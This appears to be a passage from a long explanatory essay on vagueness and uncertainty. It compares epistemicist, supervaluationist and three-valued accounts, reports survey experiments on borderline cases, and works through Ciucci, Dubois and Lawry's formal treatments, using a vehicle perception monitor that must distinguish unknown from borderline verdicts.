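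The theories have different practical consequences when people assign probabilities to their doubts. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-half probability that a person is behind the truck, and a one-half probability that an unrelated traffic light is red. The probability of both is then a quarter. Now suppose that Donald is borderline old and borderline bald. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer holds that one should be just as confident that Donald is old and bald as that he is old. An epistemicist, who thinks each claim has a hidden truth value, would normally apply the ordinary rules of probability and be less confident that he is both. Schiffer's proposal also has to account for claims that mix the borderline with the unknown. Adding "and has an even number of hairs" should lower anyone's confidence, because that part is simply unknown.

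They also differ about what happens when someone has to answer anyway. Sorensen argues that a judge who must rule on an absolute borderline case has to be insincere, because nobody can know the answer the judge announces. Lanius replies that verdicts in hard cases make new law as well as reporting existing law, so the judge can decide without claiming to have discovered anything. This resembles Fine's view that a linguistic decision can close a gap in meaning.

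### Two everyday uses of "borderline"

Some of the disagreement may come from the word "borderline". Bobzien (2013), in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, distinguishes two uses of it in ordinary speech. In the epistemic use, someone calls a colour patch borderline blue because they can't tell whether it is blue. In the classificatory use, someone sorting patches into a blue box and a green box finds one that lies between the two groups and adds a third box for "borderline blue/green".

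The difference is easy to miss because the two descriptions contain almost the same words. In the epistemic use, people can identify the patch *neither as* blue *nor as* green. In the classificatory use, they can identify it *as neither* blue nor green. Bobzien draws three consequences:

- In the epistemic use, a borderline patch may in fact be blue. In the classificatory use it cannot be, because it belongs to a third kind.
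- The epistemic use is compatible with a sharp border between blue and green, and the classificatory use is not.
- The epistemic use expresses a limit on what people can tell. The third box, if anything, shows that they have become better at telling things apart.

Both uses appear in work on perception data. Scale AI's class of "wheeled pedestrians" is a third category, so anyone who uses it has classified the person. The entry for Paul's height in the table by Ciucci and colleagues is also classificatory, because they define a middle range and place him in it. The working test for a borderline case is whether perfect measurement would leave it unsettled. This test is closer to the epistemic use, because it leaves open whether the person with the scooter is in fact a pedestrian.

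A third category can have borderline cases of its own. Bobzien calls these "borderline nestings" and distinguishes them from higher-order vagueness, where it is unclear whether a case is unclear. She argues that several philosophers who reject higher-order vagueness as incoherent have confused the two. She defends as coherent one version of higher-order vagueness in which borderline cases may exist but nobody can identify a case as clearly borderline. That version is compatible with Wright's doubts about definite borderline cases.

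### What speakers say about borderline cases

Researchers have tried to find out whether ordinary speakers think a borderline case has an answer they don't know or no answer at all. For *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates* (1999), Bonini, Osherson, Williamson and colleagues gave questionnaires to 652 students at Italian universities. Some students wrote down the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is tall, and others the greatest height that makes it false. In one of the studies, the averages were 179.55 and 164.13 centimetres, a gap of about 15 centimetres. For "old", the gap was about 14 years.

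Bonini and colleagues explained this gap by caution, although a truth-gap theory would also predict it. If people believe in a sharp boundary but do not know where it is, they will name heights safely on one side of it. To test this, the researchers asked about expressions that they took to have exact but unfamiliar boundaries, such as "at least of average height among 30-year-old Italians". Gaps appeared here too, with averages of 171.48 and 150.49 centimetres. They concluded that people represent vague words as if they had sharp boundaries in unknown places.

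Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011), in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, traced the gaps to the wording. The instructions were to give the *smallest* height that makes "tall" true, but the answer line was for any height at or above which it is true to call a man tall. Someone who thinks the smallest such height is 170 centimetres can truthfully write 180 on that line. With the original wording, Canadian students produced a gap for "tall", with averages of 182.49 and 177.30 centimetres. With a clearer question, the order reversed, to 166.88 and 173.53 centimetres, and the gaps for "old" and for "long" films also disappeared. Serchuk and colleagues also object that the questions presuppose a sharp boundary, and that a consistent epistemicist should leave them blank. The reversal makes it hard to dispute their conclusion that no experiment of this kind can reliably support any theory of vagueness.

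Alxatib and Pelletier avoided asking for a boundary. They showed 76 students in Canada a picture of five men in a police line-up, from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6 inches tall, and asked about four statements for each man. The students could answer "true", "false" or "can't tell". For the man in the middle, who was 5 feet 11 inches (about 180 centimetres), they answered as follows:

| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
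|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

Students were more willing to reject a statement than to accept its opposite. Two thirds called "he is not tall" false, but fewer than half called "he is tall" true. Alxatib and Pelletier take this as support for gaps, and they note that few students chose "can't tell", the natural answer for someone who feels ignorant. A referee suggested that students avoid that answer because it sounds like giving up. But 44.7% accepted "he is tall and not tall", which students who believed in a hidden fact should have rejected, however cautious they were, because it is false wherever the boundary lies.

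That result is also hard for a simple gap theory to explain, because the theory does not make the contradiction true. Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that listeners normally take a vague word such as "tall" to mean tall on every precisification, but switch to tall on at least one when the first reading would make a sentence trivially false. On the second reading, "tall and not tall" means that the man is in between.

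Serchuk and colleagues offered a wider choice of answers. They asked 350 students to imagine a case somewhere between the clearly rich and the clearly non-rich, or between the clearly heavy and the clearly non-heavy. The students then judged sentences such as "Susan is rich". Adding the two groups together gives these totals:

| Answer | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not true, but also not false | 104 | 29.7% |
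| Partially true and partially false | 76 | 21.7% |
| False | 70 | 20.0% |
| True or false, but I don't know which | 42 | 12.0% |
| Both true and false | 30 | 8.6% |
| True | 28 | 8.0% |

Only about one student in eight chose the epistemicist's answer. Describing Susan as "between" two groups may have encouraged the middle options, though, and epistemicists never claimed that most speakers share their theory. The most popular answer fits a truth gap, but fewer than a third of the students gave it. The way the case is presented also seems to matter, since only 66 of the 350 students (19%) accepted "Susan is rich and Susan is not rich" or its counterpart for "heavy", far fewer than accepted the contradiction about the man in the picture.

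Another sentence in the survey, "Either Susan is rich or Susan is not rich", is a problem for supervaluationists. They and epistemicists agree that it is true, but only 32% of the students called it true, while 39% called it false. The supervaluationist Rosanna Keefe has suggested that people hear such a sentence as "either definitely rich or definitely not rich", which would be false. Serchuk and colleagues find their data partly consistent with this. But in general the students did distinguish "rich" from "definitely rich", since 73% called "Susan is definitely rich" or its counterpart false, compared with 20% for the version without "definitely".

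## Why do the two fit the same three-valued logic, and where does the fit fail?

The strong Kleene tables give the car the same verdict beside the truck and beside the person with the scooter, because P starts at ½ in both scenes. One value can represent both cases because in each scene the basic statements can be made plainly true or false in more than one way, and nothing so far favours any one of them. Ciucci and colleagues show that the two cases have the same mathematics up to this point, and identify what it leaves out.

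### One set of valuations, two values

A Boolean valuation makes every atomic proposition either true (1) or false (0), and ordinary two-valued logic then fixes the value of every compound. Let E be a non-empty set of such valuations, and let w(φ) be the value that a valuation w gives to a formula φ. Each formula then has a lower and an upper value:

- lower(φ) = the smallest w(φ) for any w in E, which is 1 only if φ is true in every member;
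- upper(φ) = the largest w(φ) for any w in E, which is 1 if φ is true in at least one member.

If the lower and upper values are both 1, φ is true throughout E, and if both are 0, it is false throughout. The only other possibility is a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1, which corresponds to ½ and means that φ is true for some members of E and false for others.

For the moving car, P again stands for "a pedestrian is within two metres" and M for "the vehicle is moving". E has two members, which agree about M and disagree about P:

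| Formula | First valuation | Second valuation | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| not (P and M) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P or not P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the truck example, the two valuations are possible worlds, meaning descriptions of the street that fit everything the monitor has observed. A formula is then certain if its lower value is 1 and possible if its upper value is 1. Ciucci and colleagues write these as N(φ) = 1 ("φ is necessary", in the sense of certain) and Π(φ) = 1 ("φ is possible").

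For the person with the scooter, the valuations are precisifications, or ways of sharpening the meaning of "pedestrian". One includes people with one foot on a scooter, and the other excludes them. A lower value of 1 now means that the formula is supertrue, and an upper value of 0 means that it is "superfalse", or false on every precisification.

Proposition 4.2 in the paper by Ciucci and colleagues states that the two readings of a set E always sort formulas in the same way. The supertrue formulas are exactly the certain ones, for which N(φ) = 1. The superfalse formulas are exactly the impossible ones, for which Π(φ) = 0. Ciucci and colleagues call the proof straightforward and do not write it out, but it takes only two steps:

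1. φ is supertrue exactly when every w in E makes φ true. N(φ) = 1 has the same definition.
2. φ is superfalse exactly when every w in E makes φ false. Each w is two-valued, so this is the same as saying that no w in E makes φ true. Π(φ) = 1 means that at least one does, so φ is superfalse exactly when Π(φ) = 0.

The proposition holds for every formula. Someone who had only the set E could therefore compute every lower and upper value and still not know whether E came from a hidden kerb or a vague word.

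### Ticket holders and possible winners

The formulas leave out how the members of E are related to one another. Ciucci and colleagues explain this with a lottery. The people who bought a ticket all belong equally to the set of buyers, while the people who may hold the winning ticket are rival candidates, only one of whom can win. Before the draw, the two sets could contain exactly the same people.

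Logicians call the first kind of set conjunctive and the second disjunctive. *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information* calls the two readings "ontic" and "epistemic". On the ontic reading, the set itself describes the thing of interest, while on the epistemic reading it gives partial information about something else.

Possible worlds form a disjunctive set because exactly one of them describes the street beside the truck, and looking behind the truck would show which. For a supervaluationist, precisifications form a conjunctive set because no admissible way of sharpening "pedestrian" is the correct one. According to Ciucci and colleagues, supervaluationists give the precisifications equal standing by considering none of them appropriate, while "plurivaluationists" do so by considering all of them equally good.

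Epistemicists read the same precisifications disjunctively. They believe that one precisification draws the boundary of "pedestrian" where it really is, but that nobody can ever learn which one. The difference between the two kinds of set is therefore not the same as the difference between unknown and borderline. If epistemicism is true, both scenes involve a disjunctive set, but measurement can find the actual member only in the scene with the truck.

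A change from ½ to a definite value also means different things under the two readings. Ciucci and colleagues point out that when a description gains definite values, it becomes better informed if ½ means "unknown" and more clear-cut if ½ means "borderline". If a second camera shows that nobody is behind the truck, P changes from ½ to 0 and the monitor has gained information about the street. If a new labelling rule excludes people with one foot on a scooter, P also changes from ½ to 0, but the monitor has no more information about the street than before.

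### Why no table works for missing facts

The set E gives "P or not P" the value 1, but the Kleene tables give it ½. The tables are correct for a single step. For example, "½ and 1" is ½ because the first part could be 0 or 1, which would make the whole 0 or 1. Applying the tables to their own results can cause mistakes, because two values of ½ may depend on the same fact.

George's marital status is missing from the table of four people. "George is single or not single" is still true in every possible world, and "George is single and not single" is false in every one, but the three-valued truth tables leave both open.

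Choosing a different table would not help. If nobody has checked whether it is raining in Lima, "George is single or it is raining in Lima" should be unknown, while "George is single or not single" should be true. Both sentences use "or" to join two parts with the value ½, and a table can have only one entry for that combination. *Degrees of truth, Ill-Known sets and contradiction* therefore argues that ignorance is not an additional truth value and that no truth-functional calculus (one that computes a compound's value from the values of its parts alone) can handle it properly.

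The tables also lose information that connects different facts. As an illustration, suppose that a child has run behind either a truck or a van, and that the camera did not catch which. There are two possible worlds:

| | Child behind the truck | Child behind the van | One or the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second world | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kleene value | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The monitor should be certain that the child is behind one of the vehicles, but the tables return ½. Even the thorough semantics gives "unknown" if it starts from the two separate labels, because filling them in independently allows four combinations, including one in which the child is behind neither vehicle. Ciucci and colleagues note that such labels can describe only what is known about each proposition separately. In *Three-Valued Logics, Uncertainty Management and Rough Sets* (2014), Ciucci and Dubois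 describe this restriction as a drawback of truth-functionality.

As with partial models, the tables' only error is returning ½ too often. Ciucci and colleagues also describe conditions under which the two methods agree exactly. E must contain one valuation that makes true only the atomic propositions that every member makes true, and another that makes true every atomic proposition that any member makes true. The formula must combine its atomic propositions using only "and" and "or", with "not" directly before every one of them or before none. The car's requirement, "not P, or not M", meets these conditions in both scenes. The example with the child does not, because E would also need a world with the child behind neither vehicle and one with the child behind both.

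Databases use a three-valued logic for missing entries despite these problems. Console, Guagliardo and Libkin explain in *Approximations and Refinements of Certain Answers via Many-Valued Logics* that the certain answers to a query are preferred, but finding them takes a lot of computation. Practical systems therefore use a faster three-valued method, even though its results are often incorrect.

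### Do the tables work for borderline cases?

Fine uses an argument of the same form against three-valued tables for vague words. A blob of colour can be on the border between pink and red and also be a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is then false, because the two colours exclude each other, but "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite. Both sentences use "and" to join two indefinite parts, so no single table entry can be right for both.

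Fine calls logical links between borderline statements "penumbral connections". Ciucci and colleagues illustrate them with a rising series of heights in which the first is clearly not tall, the last is clearly tall and the others are borderline. However we make "tall" precise, anyone taller than a tall person must also be tall. With five heights, this leaves four precisifications, one for each place where "tall" could begin. If we instead label the three borderline heights ½ and fill in each one independently as tall or not tall, we get eight combinations, including four in which a shorter person counts as tall and a taller one does not.

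The objection to the tables is conclusive for George, because he is in fact either single or not. In a borderline case, the objection assumes that a person is either tall or not, which is disputed. Someone who thinks that truth comes in degrees can hold that "Paul is tall or not tall" is only half true, since each half is only half true. Ciucci and colleagues mention a related view, on which people in the middle range may count as both peripherally tall and peripherally not tall. The survey answers about Susan give this some support, since most students did not call "Either Susan is rich or Susan is not rich" true.

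Fine's blob is a harder case for defenders of truth-functional tables, because "pink and red" sounds plainly false. One possible reply uses a logic devised by Jan Łukasiewicz, which has two versions of "and". The first takes the smaller value, as Kleene's does. The second adds the two values, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0, so two halves give 0. A defender could use the second version for "pink and red" and the first for "pink and small". But whoever writes the formula must know beforehand which predicates exclude each other, and "pink and pink" comes out false if they use the second version. Supervaluationists get the right result from the set of precisifications without making this choice.

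Ciucci and colleagues do not take sides between the truth-functional and supervaluationist accounts of vagueness. They treat the sharp boundaries of the middle range as artefacts of a simple model and acknowledge that many people question truth-functionality even for vague words. They object to carrying the truth tables over to missing facts without a separate argument.

### Truth and certainty

Didier Dubois, one of Ciucci's co-authors, has made a more general criticism. In *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* (2001), Dubois and Henri Prade attribute a long-running controversy in artificial intelligence to people confusing degrees of belief with degrees of truth. In *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* (2008), Dubois similarly criticizes the confusion of truth values with states of information.

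The probability of an "or" depends on how its parts are related, as well as on their separate probabilities. If the probability that George is single is one half, so is the probability that he is not, and the probability of "single or not single" is 1. Two fair coins also each have a probability of one half of landing heads, but the probability that at least one does is three quarters. A degree of truth, by contrast, can follow a fixed table because it measures how well a description fits, which need not involve any uncertainty. If a man of 1.80 metres is tall and a man of 1.60 metres is not, it is natural to call "tall" half true of a man of 1.70 metres, even when everyone knows his height.

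The confusion can also work in the other direction. Charles Elkan argued in 1994 that fuzzy set theory, which lets things belong to a set to some degree, is inconsistent because a compound statement's degree of uncertainty cannot be computed from those of its parts. Ciucci and colleagues regard this as the same mistake, because a degree of membership need not express any uncertainty.

Ciucci and Dubois, in *Three-valued logics for incomplete information and epistemic logic* (2012), attribute some of the confusion between truth and knowledge to ordinary speech. People often say "it is true" when they mean "I know that it is true". Truth and falsehood belong to the proposition, whereas "certainly true", "certainly false" and "unknown" describe what somebody knows about it. One can represent those three states by the sets of truth values that remain possible, which are {1}, {0} and {0, 1}. Confusing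 "true" with "certainly true" is then like confusing the number 1 with the set {1}.

Their remedy is to translate Kleene's logic into a simple epistemic logic, meaning a logic for statements about what is known. It keeps every basic proposition two-valued and adds a sign, □, for "it is certain that". A second sign, ◇, means "it is possible that", and ◇a is short for "it is not certain that not a". The three Kleene values of a proposition a become three ordinary statements:

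| Kleene value of a | Translation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □a | a is certain |
| 0 | □(not a) | "not a" is certain |
| ½ | ◇a and ◇(not a) | a and "not a" are both possible |

To translate the claim that a longer formula has the value 1, one moves every "not" inward, as for the pessimistic and optimistic checks, and then puts □ in front of each atomic proposition or its negation. If a stands for "George is single", the claim that "a or not a" has the value 1 becomes "□a or □(not a)". This means that George is certainly single or certainly not single, which is false while his status is unknown. The sentence □(a or not a) means that it is certain that he is one or the other. It ought to be true in every case, and in epistemic logic it is. The anomaly disappears because the tables give the value of the first sentence, while readers had the second in mind.

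The translation also explains the mistake about the child. Let T stand for "the child is behind the truck" and V for "the child is behind the van". The monitor's evidence justifies □(T or V) but not "□T or □V", and Kleene's logic can express only the second. However, translating a formula into the richer language can, in the worst case, make it exponentially longer.

Because of Proposition 4.2, the same symbols also work for precisifications if □ means "on every precisification", or "definitely". "Definitely tall or definitely not tall" is then false of a borderline man, while "definitely, tall or not tall" is true. Keefe uses this difference to explain why so many people reject "rich or not rich". Someone who believes in degrees of truth does not need the translation, because they already treat ½ as a truth value. Ciucci and Dubois conjecture that only this kind of third value gives many-valued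 languages a clear meaning and explains why they break the laws of two-valued logic.

### What a monitor's ½ leaves out

The third value has had other meanings too. Ciucci and Dubois list six: possible, half true, undefined, unknown, inconsistent and irrelevant. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025) uses Kleene's tables for propositions that are neither true nor false. Some of these meanings require different tables. An undefined part makes the whole formula undefined, while an irrelevant part drops out and leaves the result to the others. The value of "A and B" when A is the inconclusive part shows the difference:

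| Meaning of A's value | B is true | B is false |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | ½ | 0 |
| Borderline, on Kleene's tables | ½ | 0 |
| Undefined | ½ | ½ |
| Irrelevant | 1 | 0 |

An engineer could test a few formulas to find out whether a monitor had confused "undefined" with "irrelevant". The same kind of test would not show whether it had confused "unknown" with "borderline", because their truth-table rows are identical.

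Combining several sources can hide the cause further. Ciucci and colleagues define a "consensus" operation that returns ½ when one source gives 1 and the other gives 0. Suppose a monitor combines two detectors this way. They may disagree about the area beside the truck because one has mistaken a shadow for a person, or about the scooter because their training data followed different labelling rules. The monitor returns ½ in both cases, although neither detector reported any doubt.

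Adding more truth values does not necessarily help. Console, Guagliardo and Libkin (2022), in *Propositional and predicate logics of incomplete information*, arrive at six truth values, but all six describe levels of partial knowledge. Database researchers have also proposed classifying the missing entries themselves, and *Handling SQL Nulls with Two-Valued Logic* (2020) mentions several such proposals.

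A monitor likewise has to record the cause of a ½ separately when it first assigns that value to an atomic predicate, while it still has the evidence that the view was blocked or that the person had one foot on a scooter. Evaluating formulas more precisely can remove some unnecessary ½ values, but it cannot separate the rest by cause, because the truck and the scooter produce the same set E and any calculation from E gives the same result for both.

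## How can one verdict carry both kinds of inconclusiveness?

A monitor that gives both the truck and the scooter the value ½ must record separately why each verdict is inconclusive. Jonathan Lawry, one of Ciucci's co-authors, uses ½ only for borderline cases and represents ignorance as a probability distribution over the possible assignments of truth values.

Lawry (2014), in *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases*, uses the example of a witness who tells the police that a robber was short. Anyone up to a lower height is clearly short, anyone above an upper height is clearly not short, and anyone in between is borderline. A court could accuse the witness of perjury for calling a clearly tall man short, but not for calling a borderline man short. If the witness knows that the robber's height is in the borderline range, "short" has the value ½, and learning the exact height would not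 change that. A witness who did not get a good look has to consider several heights, some of which may give "short" the value 1, others ½ and others 0.

*A Bipolar Framework for Combining Beliefs about Vague Propositions* (Lawry and Dubois, 2012) makes the same distinction for the statement that inflation in the United Kingdom is low. Someone may be unsure whether inflation is low because they haven't seen the latest figure or don't know where the limits of "low" lie. Someone who knows both may instead be certain that inflation is borderline low, and only this person should give the statement the value ½.

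A three-valued valuation gives every sentence the value 1 (clearly true), ½ (borderline) or 0 (clearly false). Lawry assumes that one valuation is correct, and a probability distribution w expresses how likely each valuation v is to be that one. Each sentence φ then has two numbers, which Lawry calls a belief pair:

- lower belief in φ = w(v(φ) = 1), the probability that φ is clearly true;
- upper belief in φ = w(v(φ) ≠ 0), the probability that φ is not clearly false.

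The upper belief minus the lower belief is the probability that φ is borderline, and 1 minus the upper belief is the probability that φ is clearly false.

### Cases that get the same verdict

Suppose that "near" means closer than some threshold, and that every threshold from 1.0 to 2.0 metres is admissible. A person less than 1.0 metre away is near on every threshold, so "near" is clearly true. A person 2.0 metres away or more is near on none, so "near" is clearly false. At any distance in between, the person is near on some thresholds but not on others, so the case is borderline.

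The table lists five people and what a monitor's sensors show about their distances. In case E, someone is standing in one of two doorways, but the sensors don't show which. The monitor returns "true" or "false" only if that verdict holds for every possible distance and every admissible threshold.

| Case | Possible distance | Monitor's verdict | Verdict set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 to 0.6 m | true | {clearly true} |
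| B | 1.3 to 1.5 m | inconclusive | {borderline} |
| C | 0.5 to 2.6 m | inconclusive | {clearly true, borderline, clearly false} |
| D | 1.7 to 2.3 m | inconclusive | {borderline, clearly false} |
| E | 0.6 m or 2.8 m | inconclusive | {clearly true, clearly false} |

The verdict set in the last column contains the outcomes that perfect information about the world could still reveal. In case B, a better rangefinder would only confirm that the person is borderline near. In case E, a look at the doorways would give a definite answer, because neither possible distance is borderline. In case C, an exact measurement might give a definite answer or show that the case is borderline. The working test for telling unknown from borderline is what a perfect measurement would show, and nobody can say that in advance for case C, so it is unknown whether case C is borderline.

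Three outcomes can form seven non-empty sets. A three-valued monitor reports {clearly true} as "true", {clearly false} as "false", and the other five sets as "inconclusive".

Adding probabilities to a verdict set gives Lawry's belief pair. Suppose that every distance in case C is equally likely. The range from 0.5 to 2.6 metres is 2.1 metres long, and the probability of each outcome is its share of that length:

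| Outcome | Distances | Length | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly true | 0.5 to 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 / 2.1 = 0.238 |
| Borderline | 1.0 to 2.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 / 2.1 = 0.476 |
| Clearly false | 2.0 to 2.6 m | 0.6 m | 0.6 / 2.1 = 0.286 |

The lower belief that the person is near is 0.238, and the upper belief is 0.238 + 0.476 = 0.714.

These numbers depend on the assumption that all distances are equally likely. If distances near the middle of the range are more likely, with a density that rises linearly to a peak at 1.55 metres and then falls linearly, the probability of a borderline case increases from 0.476 to 0.723, but the verdict set does not change. Lawry acknowledges that people may not have enough information to choose a single distribution, and suggests that later research explore using a set of distributions.

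The belief pair for case B is (0, 1), because the person is certainly borderline near. This pair is easy to misread because (0, 1) represents complete ignorance in the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, which also gives statements a lower and an upper number. In case E, if both doorways are equally likely, the pair is (0.5, 0.5). Both pairs average 0.5, so a monitor that reported only the average would give the same result for a case that is certainly borderline and one that is certainly not borderline.

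Lawry gives the numbers a practical meaning in terms of bets. Suppose that a ticket pays £1 if the person is near. The seller has to specify what happens in a borderline case, and Lawry considers three rules: the ticket loses, the ticket wins, or a fair coin decides. The fair prices are the lower belief, the upper belief and their average:

| Case | Borderline loses | Borderline wins | Coin decides |
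|---|---|---|---|
| B | £0 | £1 | £0.50 |
| C | £0.24 | £0.71 | £0.48 |
| E | £0.50 | £0.50 | £0.50 |

The price for case E is the same under every rule because the borderline outcome cannot occur. The price for case B depends only on the rule. Lawry relies on a theorem of the mathematician Jeff Paris, which implies that prices must come from a probability distribution over valuations in this way. Otherwise, someone could sell the buyer a combination of tickets that loses money whatever happens.

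### Doubt about the word itself

In the illustration, the range of admissible thresholds is known. Lawry also allows for doubt about the range, because people learn words from one another and no authority fixes their limits. Suppose a person is standing exactly 1.8 metres away, and the borderline range for "near" is equally likely to end at 1.6 or 2.0 metres. The probability is then 0.5 that the person is clearly not near and 0.5 that they are borderline near, which gives the belief pair (0, 0.5).

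Now suppose the range does end at 2.0 metres, and another person is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 metres away. The belief pair is again (0, 0.5). A better rangefinder would help with this person, but not with the one at 1.8 metres, where the missing information is about how people use "near". To distinguish the two situations, a monitor needs the joint distribution over distances and thresholds as well as the belief pair.

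Assigning probabilities to the limits of a word seems to treat those limits as hidden facts, as epistemicists do. Lawry's "epistemic stance" is weaker: people who have to decide what to assert find it useful to behave as if a correct interpretation existed. Lawry's correct interpretation can also make a case borderline, whereas Williamson's theory leaves no gap between true and false. Someone who thinks there is no correct range may find the probabilities about limits hard to interpret, but can still use those about distances.

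### Lawry's main formal results

Lawry (2015), in *Borderlines and Probabilities of Borderlines*, develops the theory for two kinds of valuation. Kleene valuations compute compounds with the strong Kleene tables, while supervaluations check every precisification. With Kleene valuations, both the lower and the upper belief obey the usual addition rule for probabilities:

belief in (φ or ψ) = belief in φ + belief in ψ − belief in (φ and ψ).

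With supervaluations, the lower belief in an "or" can be greater than the addition rule gives, and the upper belief can be smaller. In case C, the lower belief is 0.238 for "near", 0.286 for "not near" and 0 for "near and not near", so the addition rule gives "near or not near" a lower belief of 0.524. The remaining 0.476 is the probability of a borderline case, in which Kleene's tables give the sentence the value ½. With supervaluations, the lower belief is 1, because the sentence is true at every threshold.

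Lawry shows that a three-valued valuation is a supervaluation exactly when the negation of a borderline sentence is borderline, every classical tautology is true, and classically equivalent sentences have the same value. Lawry considers the case for the last two conditions very strong if the middle value ½ means "unknown", but leaves the choice open if it means "borderline". In an experiment by David Ripley, people saw a circle at various distances from a square and rated the sentence "the circle is near the square and it isn't near the square". They seemed more willing to accept it when the distance was borderline, although Lawry calls the results somewhat inconclusive.

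If the precisifications include every combination of truth values for the borderline propositions, the two kinds of valuation give the same belief pair for formulas like the car's requirement. For other formulas, the supervaluation pair is at least as narrow.

In fuzzy logic, "and" takes the smaller of two degrees of truth and "or" the larger. Lawry also proves that the averages of Kleene belief pairs can reproduce every assignment of degrees that follows these rules. The distribution must cover only valuations that form a sequence from vaguest to sharpest, each keeping all the definite values of the one before. The only uncertainty is then how sharply to interpret the words. If the witness calls the robber short to degree 0.6, the police can infer that the witness considers the robber clearly short with probability 0.2 and borderline short with probability 0.8.

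Case C does not meet this condition, because the person may be clearly near or clearly not near. The formula that works for the witness would turn Case C's average of 0.476 into a lower belief of 0 and an upper belief of 0.952, but the correct values are 0.238 and 0.714. Lawry calls the condition a strong assumption that will often fail in practice.

Lawry also describes how to update beliefs on learning that a statement is borderline. Someone told that Ethel is borderline short learns something about her height, unlike someone told only that it is unknown whether she is short. Similarly, a reliable report that the person in case C is borderline near would narrow the possible distances to between 1.0 and 2.0 metres.

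Lawry gives an example with two throws of a fair die. The claim that one number is "about" another is true if they are equal, borderline if they differ by one, and false otherwise. Before the throws, the belief pair for "the sum is about 5" is (0.111, 0.333), because 4 of the 36 outcomes have a sum of 5 and 12 have a sum of 4, 5 or 6. Someone then learns that "the higher throw is about 3" is borderline. The higher throw must be a 2 or a 4, which leaves ten outcomes. Two of them have a sum of 5, and five have a sum of 4, 5 or 6, so the belief pair rises to (0.2, 0.5).

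This kind of updating requires ½ to have one fixed meaning. *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (2014) also combines Kleene's logic with probabilities, but allows the third value to express either a lack of knowledge or an uncertainty "deeply rooted in the reality". If the value could mean either, someone who learned only that "near" had the third value in case C could not rule out any distances.

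### Combining frames

Requirements usually cover many moments, so a monitor also has to combine verdict sets from successive camera frames. One method is to take an outcome from each set in every possible way, apply the Kleene tables to each combination and collect the results. Suppose that the requirement is "near in at least one of two frames", and that the first frame is like case B and the second like case E:

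| First frame | Second frame | Near in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| borderline | clearly true | clearly true |
| borderline | clearly false | borderline |

The result is {clearly true, borderline}. Adding just one more truth value, so that a monitor could return "true", "false", "unknown" or "borderline", would be simpler, but none of these four describes the result. "Borderline" would wrongly exclude the possibility that the requirement is clearly true. "Unknown" would wrongly exclude the borderline outcome if it means what it means for case E. If it means that any outcome is possible, the verdict omits the fact that the requirement is not clearly false.

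The same method works for formulas with "always" and "eventually", but it can fail when the frames are related. Suppose that both frames are like case E, but the person cannot have moved between them. The distance is then 0.6 metres in both frames or 2.8 metres in both. The requirement is "near in the first frame, and not near in the second". Combining the separate sets gives four combinations, although only two of them can occur:

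| First frame | Second frame | Near, then not near | Can it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 0.6 m | clearly false | yes |
| 0.6 m | 2.8 m | clearly true | no |
| 2.8 m | 0.6 m | clearly false | no |
| 2.8 m | 2.8 m | clearly false | yes |

The correct verdict set is {clearly false}, but the separate sets give {clearly true, clearly false}. As with the child behind the truck or the van, the method loses the connection between two facts.

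A monitor can calculate the wrong probabilities even when its verdict set is right. Suppose the requirement is that nobody is near in any of ten frames, and a person at an unknown distance, as in case C, stands still throughout. The probability of a clear violation is 0.238, the same as for a single frame. A monitor that treated the ten distances as independent would calculate 1 − (1 − 0.238)¹⁰, or about 0.93. Both calculations allow all three outcomes, so comparing the verdict sets would not reveal the mistake.

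Lawry and Dubois encounter the same problem when they combine the beliefs of two people. In one example, the first person thinks that a statement is clearly false with probability 0.7 and borderline with probability 0.3. The second thinks that it is clearly true with probability 0.4 and borderline with probability 0.6. Lawry and Dubois's consensus operation returns "borderline" if one view is "clearly true" and the other "clearly false", or if both are "borderline". Otherwise, it returns the definite view. The probability that the combined view is "borderline" is 0.46 if the two views are independent, but it can be anything from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on how they are related. Lawry and Dubois therefore include the joint distribution of the two views in the operation.

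### Keeping the frames together

Thresholds can also be related across frames. Suppose a person is exactly 1.3 metres away in the first frame and exactly 1.5 metres away in the second. Both distances are borderline, so the Kleene tables make "not near, then near" borderline too. But if "near" keeps the same meaning in both frames, the statement is false on every threshold, because any threshold that excludes someone at 1.3 metres also excludes someone at 1.5 metres. Supervaluations give the correct result if each precisification uses a single threshold throughout, but they fail if the borderline values are filled in independently, as with the rising series of heights.

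An exact method has to preserve both kinds of connection. For the distance illustration, it could work as follows:

1. List every history, meaning every sequence of distances that fits the measurements and whatever else is known about how people move.
2. For each history, evaluate the whole formula at every admissible threshold, using the same threshold in all frames.
3. Label the history "clearly true" if the formula is true at every threshold, "clearly false" if it is false at every threshold, and "borderline" otherwise.
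4. Collect the labels into a verdict set. If the histories have probabilities, add them up for each label to get the belief pair.

The order of the steps matters because a possible distance and an admissible threshold can both be represented by a two-valued valuation. A monitor that pooled every pair of a history and a threshold, and checked only whether all the pairs yielded the same verdict, would report any disagreement as "inconclusive" without distinguishing unknown from borderline.

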